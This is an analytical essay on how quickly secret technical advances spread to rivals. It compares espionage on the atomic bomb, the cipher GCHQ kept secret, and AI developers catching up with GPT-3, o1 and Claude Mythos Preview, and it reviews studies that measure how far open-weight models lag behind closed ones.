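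Leaks can also mislead. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that aroused Soviet interest but did not work. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), Soviet scientists kept trying to turn the main idea into a practical weapon until early 1954, while also developing a different design of their own. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, once told Pais he hoped Fuchs had told the Russians everything he knew about the hydrogen bomb, because it would set them back several years.

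The first American test of a true hydrogen bomb, in November 1952, made the Soviet effort more urgent but did not shorten the search for a design very much. Soviet designers learned nothing useful from the test about how to build such a bomb, and they found the right principle themselves more than a year later.

### Three physicists and a paper bomb

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested how much protection secrecy still gave by hiring two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from public information, with the help of a computer. A third joined a year later, and the experiment ended in April 1967 (Wellerstein 2012, *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967*). After about three person-years, they had a credible design for a plutonium bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003),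 a bomb built to this design would have had roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

The Nth Country Experiment left out engineering and manufacture. Livermore's staff could run tests for the three physicists, using only openly known techniques, and the physicists already knew that nuclear bombs work. Their result is good evidence that secrecy no longer kept a competent team from designing a bomb, but it does not show how long a poor country would need to produce the plutonium and assemble the weapon.

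The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the opposing case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and cannot fully write down, such as a designer's sense of which calculation to distrust. After interviewing American weapons designers, they argued that bomb-making relies on it so heavily that the ability could partly disappear if a generation of designers retired without training successors. They also pointed out that later nuclear programmes generally took longer than the first, although everyone by then knew that a bomb was possible. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took more than five years to go from deciding to build its own bomb in January 1947 to testing it in October 1952.

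Groves would have agreed about the value of skill. According to Wellerstein, the generals meant secrecy to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to get, not to deny it to them for ever. But slow programmes are ambiguous evidence that tacit knowledge mattered, because they also faced material shortages. The Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors in a country wrecked by war, and Britain was short of money. Missing skill and missing factories both caused delay, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

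### A cipher discovered twice

Cryptography comes closer than nuclear physics to testing the effect of secrecy alone, because developing a new cipher doesn't require materials such as uranium. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private a second key that unlocks it.

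In the best-known version, the recipient multiplies two prime numbers and publishes the product along with an exponent. If the primes are 3 and 11, the product is 33, and the published exponent can be 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out the private exponent, but when the primes are hundreds of digits long, no one has a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer.

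James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method based on prime numbers in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method of agreeing on keys in 1976. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a system essentially the same as Cocks's. GCHQ had kept the general idea to itself for about six years and the practical cipher for less than four.

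As far as anyone knows, the American academics had no hint of the British work, so these gaps show how long unaided rediscovery took. GCHQ did not normally publish its research on ciphers, so outsiders could infer nothing from its silence about this one. The physicists of 1940, by contrast, had been publishing openly before they stopped. The need for tacit skill gave GCHQ little protection, because a programmer who read the few lines of arithmetic above could test them the same afternoon, though making a secure product takes more care. GCHQ also seems to have made little practical use of its lead, and after 1977 its secrecy mainly deprived three employees of credit.

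Public research on ciphers alarmed the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society of engineers that publishing such work might break export laws. The agency's director then sought a compromise, and in 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, while remaining free to ignore its advice.

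This resembled Breit's scheme, but the circumstances were much less favourable. Breit was asking fellow physicists for help as German troops overran France, and the carbon figure and Turner's plutonium paper were still unpublished. The NSA was asking academics to trust an agency that had an interest in reading other people's messages, at a time when businesses wanted better ciphers. The central cryptographic methods had been in print for years, so even if everyone had complied, the scheme could only have delayed refinements.

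### Where AI differs from the bomb

The need for fissile material could slow a bomb programme even after secrets leaked. Stalin had the American design in 1945 but waited four more years for a bomb. About half of the 600,000 people in his programme were mining uranium or looking for it. Holloway reports that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in a German town saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Groves tried to corner the world's uranium supply, and governments have controlled fissile material closely ever since.

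A rival AI developer that learns a method for cutting the cost of a training run by a third can try it on a small model with chips it already has, then use it in its next large run. Computing power is expensive and the best chips are scarce, but companies can buy or rent them commercially. The delay after a leak may therefore be weeks or months, whereas the bomb took years. Most AI methods fall between the bomb and the cipher. They need more equipment than a cipher does, and some need the practical skill that experienced staff carry with them, but a competitor can usually find out quickly whether they work.

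A trained model has no real nuclear equivalent. Fuchs could carry a description of a bomb out of Los Alamos, but the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium. Somebody who copies a model's weights gets the finished product, so the two or three years that espionage saved the Soviet Union are a poor guide to how much time this kind of theft saves.

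## How quickly rivals matched GPT-3, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview

AI developers have caught up with one another much faster than the Soviet Union caught up with the Manhattan Project. Seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished training a better model. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. For about a month in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed a demanding hacking test. All three gaps are hard to interpret because rivals had already begun some of the work before they saw the result they matched.

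### Nine models like GPT-3

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is a detailed history of the GPT-3 case. Ben Cottier wrote it during a fellowship at the research organisation, spending about 500 hours on it, mostly between April and August 2022. He consulted around 30 experts, of whom about 17 had experience developing large language models and the rest worked on AI governance.

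Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. He called a model GPT-3-like if it learned to predict text, used its whole network for every prediction and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven qualified, and he kept the other two, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, because they looked like attempts at such a model that fell short.

He looked for four mechanisms of diffusion:

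- Open publication: the developer releases a model, its code or its method to everyone.
- Replication: another developer trains a model of the same design from scratch and comes within 2% of the original on the same tests.
- Incremental research: another developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets something as good or better.
- Multiple discovery: two developers reach the same result independently, which is independent rediscovery under another name.

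He left out leaks and espionage because he knew of no case involving them. His not knowing of any is weak evidence that none occurred, since competent thieves would avoid detection. Until May 2022, nearly all the spread came through incremental research. Developers who could afford to copy GPT-3 generally preferred to build a larger model or one that worked in another language.

These are the main models in his timeline:

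| Model | Developer | Training finished (estimate) | Months after GPT-3's publication | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 7 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | By May 2021 | 12 | Possibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | June 2021 | 13 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | July 2021 | 14 | Better |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | 18 | Better |
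| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | 20 | Worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | 20 | Similar |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | July 2022 | 26 | Similar |

Cottier puts the time to a successful replication of GPT-3 at 23 months, from its publication to Meta's publication of OPT-175B in May 2022. His figure of seven months for Gopher runs from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training. DeepMind did not announce Gopher for another year, so anyone comparing the dates of the two papers would have concluded that DeepMind needed 19 months.

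OpenAI's head start differs from both figures. Cottier guessed that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, about 14 months before DeepMind had a better model. The seven-month figure is the best guide to how quickly DeepMind moved once the result was public, though it includes some work DeepMind had already done. Cottier considered Gopher an unusually fast case.

### Why the copy was cheaper

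Meta set out to reproduce GPT-3, not to beat it. Its researchers called the result comparable in *OPT* (2022), the paper that introduced the model. Cottier found OPT-175B about 2% less accurate on average across 14 tests, so it only just met his standard for a replication. He estimated what each model took to build, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
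| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's. Much of the saving came from a newer chip. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, and Meta used its successor, the A100, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work. The A100's peak speed is two and a half times as high, and it has more memory, so a large model fits on fewer chips. Google's cloud service rented the two at similar prices. If Meta got the full sixfold benefit, all other improvements combined cut the cost by a factor of only about 1.2. The estimates are too rough for an exact division, but most of the fall in cost evidently came from a better chip that Nvidia sold to everyone, rather than from leaked methods.

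Free software also made the job easier. OpenAI had not released the tools it used to split GPT-3 across chips, but Nvidia released its own, Megatron-LM, and then published a paper explaining how to spread training across thousands of chips. The developers of OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all used Megatron-LM. Nvidia has a commercial reason to help people train large models, because they do it on its hardware. A laboratory that keeps such a method secret therefore has to consider whether a supplier will give away an equivalent.

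A still more valuable method appeared in March 2022, too late for Meta to use. DeepMind found that developers had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text. Its researchers fitted a formula to the error L that a model makes when predicting text:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training takes roughly 6ND operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted error of 2.00 and about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Cottier found that a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would reach the same predicted error with the fewest operations, 1.05 × 10²³.

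DeepMind published the formula, which fits on one line and cuts the computing needed by two-thirds. It is a good example of a method worth withholding, because a rival with enough text and chips could apply it in its next training run.

Even with the newer chips and free software, few organisations could build such a model. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3's publication, the only organisations to have publicly done so were companies with over $10 million and serious AI research, or partnerships that included such a company. He estimated that somebody with a total computing budget of $2 million would have needed skills and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, he thought, about four people with two years of relevant full-time experience between them could have built one, because they could afford some failed runs.

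### Was the paper 99% of the damage?

For the richest laboratories, Cottier's findings largely support EleutherAI's claim that publishing the GPT-3 paper did more than 99% of the damage. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier thought they had not realized how useful larger language models would be or how predictably they would improve with scale. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software.

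However, Geoffrey Irving, who left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019 and later helped lead the work on Gopher, told Cottier that his DeepMind colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived. GPT-3, he said, "did add an organizational push." Google took 18 months to train a better model than GPT-3, even though it had plenty of money. Cottier thought Google had paid less attention to scale. A former Google engineer told him that the company could have built a GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether it would have been a priority.

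The publicity came later than EleutherAI's claim implies. OpenAI tried to avoid hype in the GPT-3 paper and published it without the blog post that usually accompanied its big results. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of the level they later reached. They took off in mid-July, when people with early access to the API posted their experiments on Twitter. The most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working code. If publicity did the most to speed up rivals, some of that speedup came from letting people use the model.

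That distinction matters for restricted sharing, because a laboratory could decide separately whether to publish a paper, even a dull one, and whether to sell a striking product. But Cottier could not establish that the excitement in July changed any leading developer's plans. Specialists at DeepMind and Google were unlikely to need Twitter to learn about a major paper in their field, and some may have heard about GPT-3 before it came out.

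The other half of EleutherAI's argument was that if volunteers could build such a model, just about anyone could. *EleutherAI* describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Their GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest publicly available English model of its type when they released it. But it was smaller than GPT-3, with 20 billion parameters, took about 30% as much computing and performed worse. The cloud company CoreWeave gave the group free computing in return for testing its hardware, but could not provide enough chips for a full-sized model. The lead developer thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill to build one if it had more chips. Cottier suspected that this was too optimistic.

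Several developers were clearly trying to match GPT-3, but far fewer had succeeded by the middle of 2021. Of the six rival models that EleutherAI listed, Megatron-LM (the name of both Nvidia's model and its software) and Turing-NLG came before GPT-3 and were much smaller. PanGu-α had 200 billion parameters, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, and it probably performed worse than GPT-3. Cottier was only 50% confident that HyperCLOVA was as powerful as GPT-3.

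Published details also helped, especially the smaller teams. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers in the network or the size of each adjustment to its parameters, and finding good ones takes many trial runs. Cottier estimated that publishing all of them saves a replicator about 8% of its total computing cost, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI copied OpenAI's settings because it could not afford to search for its own. Cottier's study puts the time this saved at two weeks in one place and a month in another.

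He thought that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks, and that a lack of suitable public data delayed EleutherAI by perhaps another month. These are guesses with wide intervals, but it makes sense that a poorer team would gain more from having each missing piece. DeepMind and Google already had their own code and probably gained little from other groups' code.

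So the 99% claim is roughly right about DeepMind and Google if it means that knowing the result mattered far more to them than anything OpenAI withheld. It is wrong about almost everyone else. They knew just as well that GPT-3 was possible, but computing was expensive and nobody with a similar model would let them download it. They could not get one for two years, until Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers who applied. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get it, many more than had built such a model.

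### Publishing late

OpenAI and DeepMind also held their papers back. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. He thought both waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. An OpenAI employee told another researcher that the wait was nerve-racking because a rival might publish first, and that a few months "doesn't really count."

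Cottier thought both delays probably slowed the spread of such models, though he made no precise estimate. This is believable for GPT-3, because rivals prompted by the paper started four months later than they might have, and no one is known to have reached the same scale in the meantime. It is harder to believe that nine months of silence about Gopher had as much effect, since GPT-3 was already widely known and Gopher was a larger and better version of the same idea. Gopher's paper contained useful lessons about training large models, but other developers had already finished several such models by the time it appeared.

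### Six months or seven years

Cottier's best guess was that if OpenAI had trained GPT-3 but published neither the model nor the scaling laws behind it, someone else would have discovered one or the other within six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. The scaling laws were formulas that predicted how much a model would improve with size.

He based this on when experts would have expected a model of GPT-3's size. Extending the average trends in training computation gave a date 25 months after the real one. Leading models often use about ten times as much computing as the trend suggests, and allowing for that brought the figure down to two months. A researcher who had trained large models told him that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories forward by about a year. He gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

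0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier then cut the estimate to six months, partly because the former Google engineer had found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising, and partly because interest in such models had been growing since 2018. The estimate therefore rests on one set of trends interpreted in two ways, a couple of expert opinions and much judgement. He knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans.

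He used the same six months as his estimate of how much GPT-3 had sped up work at those two companies. If that is right, DeepMind would have needed about 13 months from May 2020 to train Gopher without the demonstration, instead of seven. That is close to the two-to-one ratio of the invented figures in the earlier calculation of expected head starts. Putting 13 and 7 into the same formula, with OpenAI's core team of 25 and the same invented leak rate, gives an expected head start from May 2020 of 6.4 months if OpenAI had kept quiet and 4.7 months once it had published. By this estimate, the demonstration shortened OpenAI's expected head start by less than two months, because a secret that 25 people know might well have leaked anyway before DeepMind caught up on its own.

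One participant in an online forum debate about OpenAI in 2023 gave a much larger estimate, guessing that without the company, the world would have waited another three to seven years for something with ChatGPT's capabilities. The commenter called this "just my eyeballing" and asked others for better estimates. Another participant thought Google and others had been only about six months from releasing similar products.

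The estimates of six months and three to seven years are for different scenarios. Cottier imagined that one model and its scaling laws had not been published, and asked when somebody would have found an equivalent. The commenter imagined that OpenAI had not made two of its bets, and asked about a more advanced result. Those bets were scaling up GPT-2 into GPT-3 and training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made ChatGPT much easier to use. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals would have needed 18 months to try each of three successive ideas that OpenAI tried first. Losing one idea would delay them by 18 months, and losing all three by four and a half years.

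The gap is partly a real disagreement, because the commenter believed that few organisations would have made those bets soon. For GPT-3 alone, Cottier has the better evidence, because DeepMind had started scaling up before OpenAI published. But DeepMind's work does not quite show what would have happened without OpenAI, since Irving had just joined from there. Google's six months does not show it either, because by 2022 Google had been learning from GPT-3 for two years.

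Cottier's figure is more relevant to a laboratory deciding whether to publish a finished result. The forum estimate would be more relevant to a laboratory deciding whether to spend years advancing the frontier, if anyone could make the estimate more reliable.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI revealed much less about o1 than it had about GPT-3. The newer model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems and would place among the top 500 American students in a qualifying test for the national mathematics olympiad. It attributed these results to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or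 the size of the model.

OpenAI showed a few samples of o1's reasoning but hid the rest from users. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that developers had to pay for text they couldn't read. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the text, including competitive advantage, and it would have been valuable to a rival for distillation.

The announcement still revealed the general technique as well as the fact that such a model was possible. A competent reader could guess that mathematics and programming were the places to start, because a computer can check the answers in both. Rivals may also have had some warning, because Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry.

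DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after OpenAI's announcement. The full model, DeepSeek-R1, followed on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and published a paper about how it was made. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and that o1 scored 79.2%.

According to that paper, DeepSeek's researchers began with a general language model that the company had already built. They gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right and for setting out its work in the required format. They used no worked examples of reasoning at this stage. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and the training method compared them with one another. If r is the reward for one answer, that answer's advantage A is:

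A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers, and the one right answer earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. Over thousands of steps, the model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to write longer chains of reasoning without examples to copy.

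This version, called R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1, the researchers first trained the general model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. They then trained it on about 800,000 more examples, most of which their own models had produced, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The paper also describes two approaches that had not worked for them, and knowing which ideas to drop can save a competitor months.

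DeepSeek had a head start when it built R1, so its release does not show that a developer can start from nothing and match a hidden method in four months. DeepSeek had published the group-comparison technique in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. It also already had a strong general model and people who knew how to use reinforcement learning. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The demonstration of o1 may have led DeepSeek to put more effort into something it was already trying, as GPT-3 did at DeepMind, but we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the work it inspired.

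### Copying the published recipe

Other groups tried DeepSeek's method almost as soon as it was published. Within about a week, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned to solve a number puzzle, and put the cost at under $30. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported a similar result using a seven-billion-parameter model and 8,000 mathematics problems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, started a public project to rebuild the parts of R1 that DeepSeek had not released, including its training data and code.

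These quick successes are good evidence that the central idea works outside DeepSeek. But they used much smaller models than R1, and a model that learns a number puzzle is far less capable than one that rivals o1.

A more demanding attempt took until March 2025, when researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University described DAPO, a system that used a 32-billion-parameter model. Their first try at DeepSeek's method scored only 30 points on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47 for a model of the same size. The researchers complained that DeepSeek, like OpenAI, had left out important details. They found several improvements of their own, such as discarding problems on which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, because the formula above gives no useful signal when all the answers score the same. With these changes, their model reached 50 points in half as many training steps as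 DeepSeek had used.

ByteDance had money, experienced engineers and DeepSeek's paper, but it still needed about two months to get past a gap the paper had left. This is a small case of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi found among weapons designers, although the gap closed in weeks rather than years. A laboratory that publishes the outline of a method but not its practical details may keep some advantage over even a strong competitor, but probably not for long.

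### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 Anthropic, a developer that presents safety as central to its purpose, restricted access to a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. By May, AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed it in 3 of 10 runs.

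GPT-5.5 looks more like parallel development than the result of a leak or a response to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. Developers take months to build a leading model. Meta spent about 78 days producing OPT-175B, including 33 days of training, and took another four months to publish it, even though it was copying GPT-3, a two-year-old model with a published design. OpenAI could hardly have learned of Mythos Preview in April and then planned, trained and prepared a rival for testing by May, so most of the work on GPT-5.5 must have come before the announcement.

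The two companies also had similar reasons to develop the same capability. Both were buying large amounts of computing and training models to write software, which draws on many of the same skills as finding weaknesses in it. Two models that improve at similar speeds will pass a fixed test at about the same time, even if neither developer learns from the other.

The timing does not rule out a leak. Mythos Preview existed inside Anthropic before April, so information could have reached OpenAI before the announcement. OpenAI could also have added a stolen technique late, since the last stages of training may take weeks while training the whole model takes months. Better evidence of a leak would be an unusual method that appeared in both models, or a record of somebody copying files. Test scores can't provide such evidence, because different methods can produce the same score.

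The test is also a coarse measure. If a model finishes in 3 of 10 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A model with a 10% chance of success on each run would fail all ten about a third of the time. An earlier model might therefore have been able to finish the sequence occasionally and still have failed every run. The one-month gap between Anthropic and OpenAI depends partly on luck and on when AISI tested each model.

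Limiting access to Mythos Preview could still have been worthwhile, because it kept the model from most potential attackers while defenders looked for weaknesses. That benefit did not depend on slowing OpenAI. But other developers did not need access to Mythos Preview to build a model with similar abilities. However well Anthropic guarded its model and methods, it could control who used those abilities only until another laboratory matched them, which took about a month on this test.

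The gaps of seven months for GPT-3, four for o1 and one for Mythos Preview measure different things, so they don't show a steady fall in the time rivals need. The first runs from a paper to the end of a rival's training, the second from one announcement to another, and the third from one test result to another. If GPT-3 is measured between announcements, as o1 is, the gap is 12 months, ending when Naver announced the first plausible match. All three cases are also famous partly because rivals caught up quickly. The comparison would miss a method that stayed secret for three years, and outsiders might not know that it existed.

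## How far followers trail the leading models

A few famous cases are a poor sample, so several groups have measured the gap across many models instead. They take a follower's score on some test and look for the date when a leading model first reached it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

gap = D − T

where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) scored at least as well. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index that combines several hard tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the gap was 3.4 months. But the best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months are the age of the level GLM-5.2 had matched, and they don't tell us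 how long a follower will need to get from 51 to 60.

Most of these studies treat open-weight models as the followers, which is convenient because anyone can test them. But a laboratory's nearest rivals often keep their models closed too.

### Putting different tests on one scale

A single test rarely lasts long enough to measure a lag over several years. Early models all score near zero on it, and within a year or two the best ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale by assuming that a model's score on a test follows

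score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is one unit higher and α is 2, it scores 88%. The researchers chose the values of C, D and α that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models.

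On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. This equals a little over four months of improvement, so closed competitors were also close together.

A single overall score for each model hides differences between skills. Anthropic's models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted and worse on a visual one, while Google's did the reverse. A follower can therefore be close behind in one skill and far behind in another.

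### Three months, four months or seven

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes a rescaled version of this measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it put the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2023 at three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

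For each day, they took the best open-weight model available, found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better, and counted the days since then. The result depends heavily on what counts as "significantly" better. Kimi K2.6, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its release day. If no better open-weight model had appeared by 28 May, the lag that day would have been more than six months.

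But these scores are uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026. Edwards and Emberson therefore counted a follower as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of simulated repeats of the data. When they required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose from four months to six.

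The lags are somewhat longer on tests of particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trail by about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

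GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro did less well on the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cybersecurity even when it was new. V4-Pro was therefore at least seven months behind on this test, so AISI's headline range understates its lag. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

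These lags can be measured only after a follower catches up, so the average leaves out any gap that is still open. When AISI published its figures, neither open-weight model had come near Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, whose scores had jumped in April. If an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview in April 2027, that will be a one-year lag that the July 2026 figures did not show. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported. That difference in scores can't be converted into months until a follower closes it.

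### The falling price of yesterday's model

Followers catch up partly because reaching any given capability takes less computation over time, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI thinks the name may be misleading, because much of the improvement may come from better training data.

Algorithmic progress at the frontier is the capability the leading developer gains from better methods while using the same amount of computation. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the reduction in computation needed to match something a leader has already done. Catch-up can be much faster because a follower knows the target is reachable, can read whatever the leader published, and can train on the leader's outputs.

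Published estimates of the yearly fall differ enormously:

- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the computation needed had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a fall of about three times a year.
- Ho and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on joining tests together, put it at about six times a year, with a range from one (no progress at all) to 50.
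- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put catch-up at 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025.

If the computation falls by a factor of r each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln r months. The same arithmetic shows how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would take to match the leader's present model. It also gives the value of a secret method that cuts the cost of a training run by a third, measured in months of ordinary progress:

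| Yearly fall | Computation halves in | Follower with a tenth of the computing catches up in | A one-third saving is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 months | 4.4 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months | 2.7 months |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 6.7 months | 1.2 months |

At the fastest rate, even a valuable secret soon stops mattering to a follower. But that rate already reflects whatever followers learned from the leaders, by any route, so it can't be used to estimate how long a rival would need if it had learned nothing from them.

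### Why the rates disagree

The 2024 paper counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It left out the later training that turned ordinary language models into reasoning models such as o1. MIRI's figure includes this later training, which accounts for much of the improvement in recent models.

MIRI also chose its models differently, drawing a line for each level of capability through the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them. The median line showed a 16-fold fall a year, and an average with subjective weights showed a 60-fold fall. Because the method picks out record lows, a model whose computation has been underestimated will look like a breakthrough. Starting from an inefficiently trained model also exaggerates the fall. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scored 147.4 in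 July 2025. Less than seven months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on about an 86th of the computation. That implies a fall of some 3,000-fold a year, but xAI had probably used far more computation than it needed, since GPT-5 beat Grok 4 within a month on about an eighth as much. Epoch labels its computing estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

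The estimate of six times rests on a different weak point. Ho and colleagues assumed in 2025 that capability C depends on training computation F as

C = k ln F + b

where k is how much a model gains from more computation and b is the quality of its methods and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the yearly fall is e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times. They took k from just 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation alone would have given four times a year, and the third would have given 20. They also left out models that they knew to be distilled, because the computation behind such a model includes some of its teacher's. That makes sense for measuring methods, but followers do use distillation, so leaving it out probably makes catch-up look slower than it is.

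The same method may also help a large developer more than a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and of the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the largest training runs of 2017 gave a factor of 77. Most of the other improvements they tested saved less than half the computation and did not become more valuable with scale.

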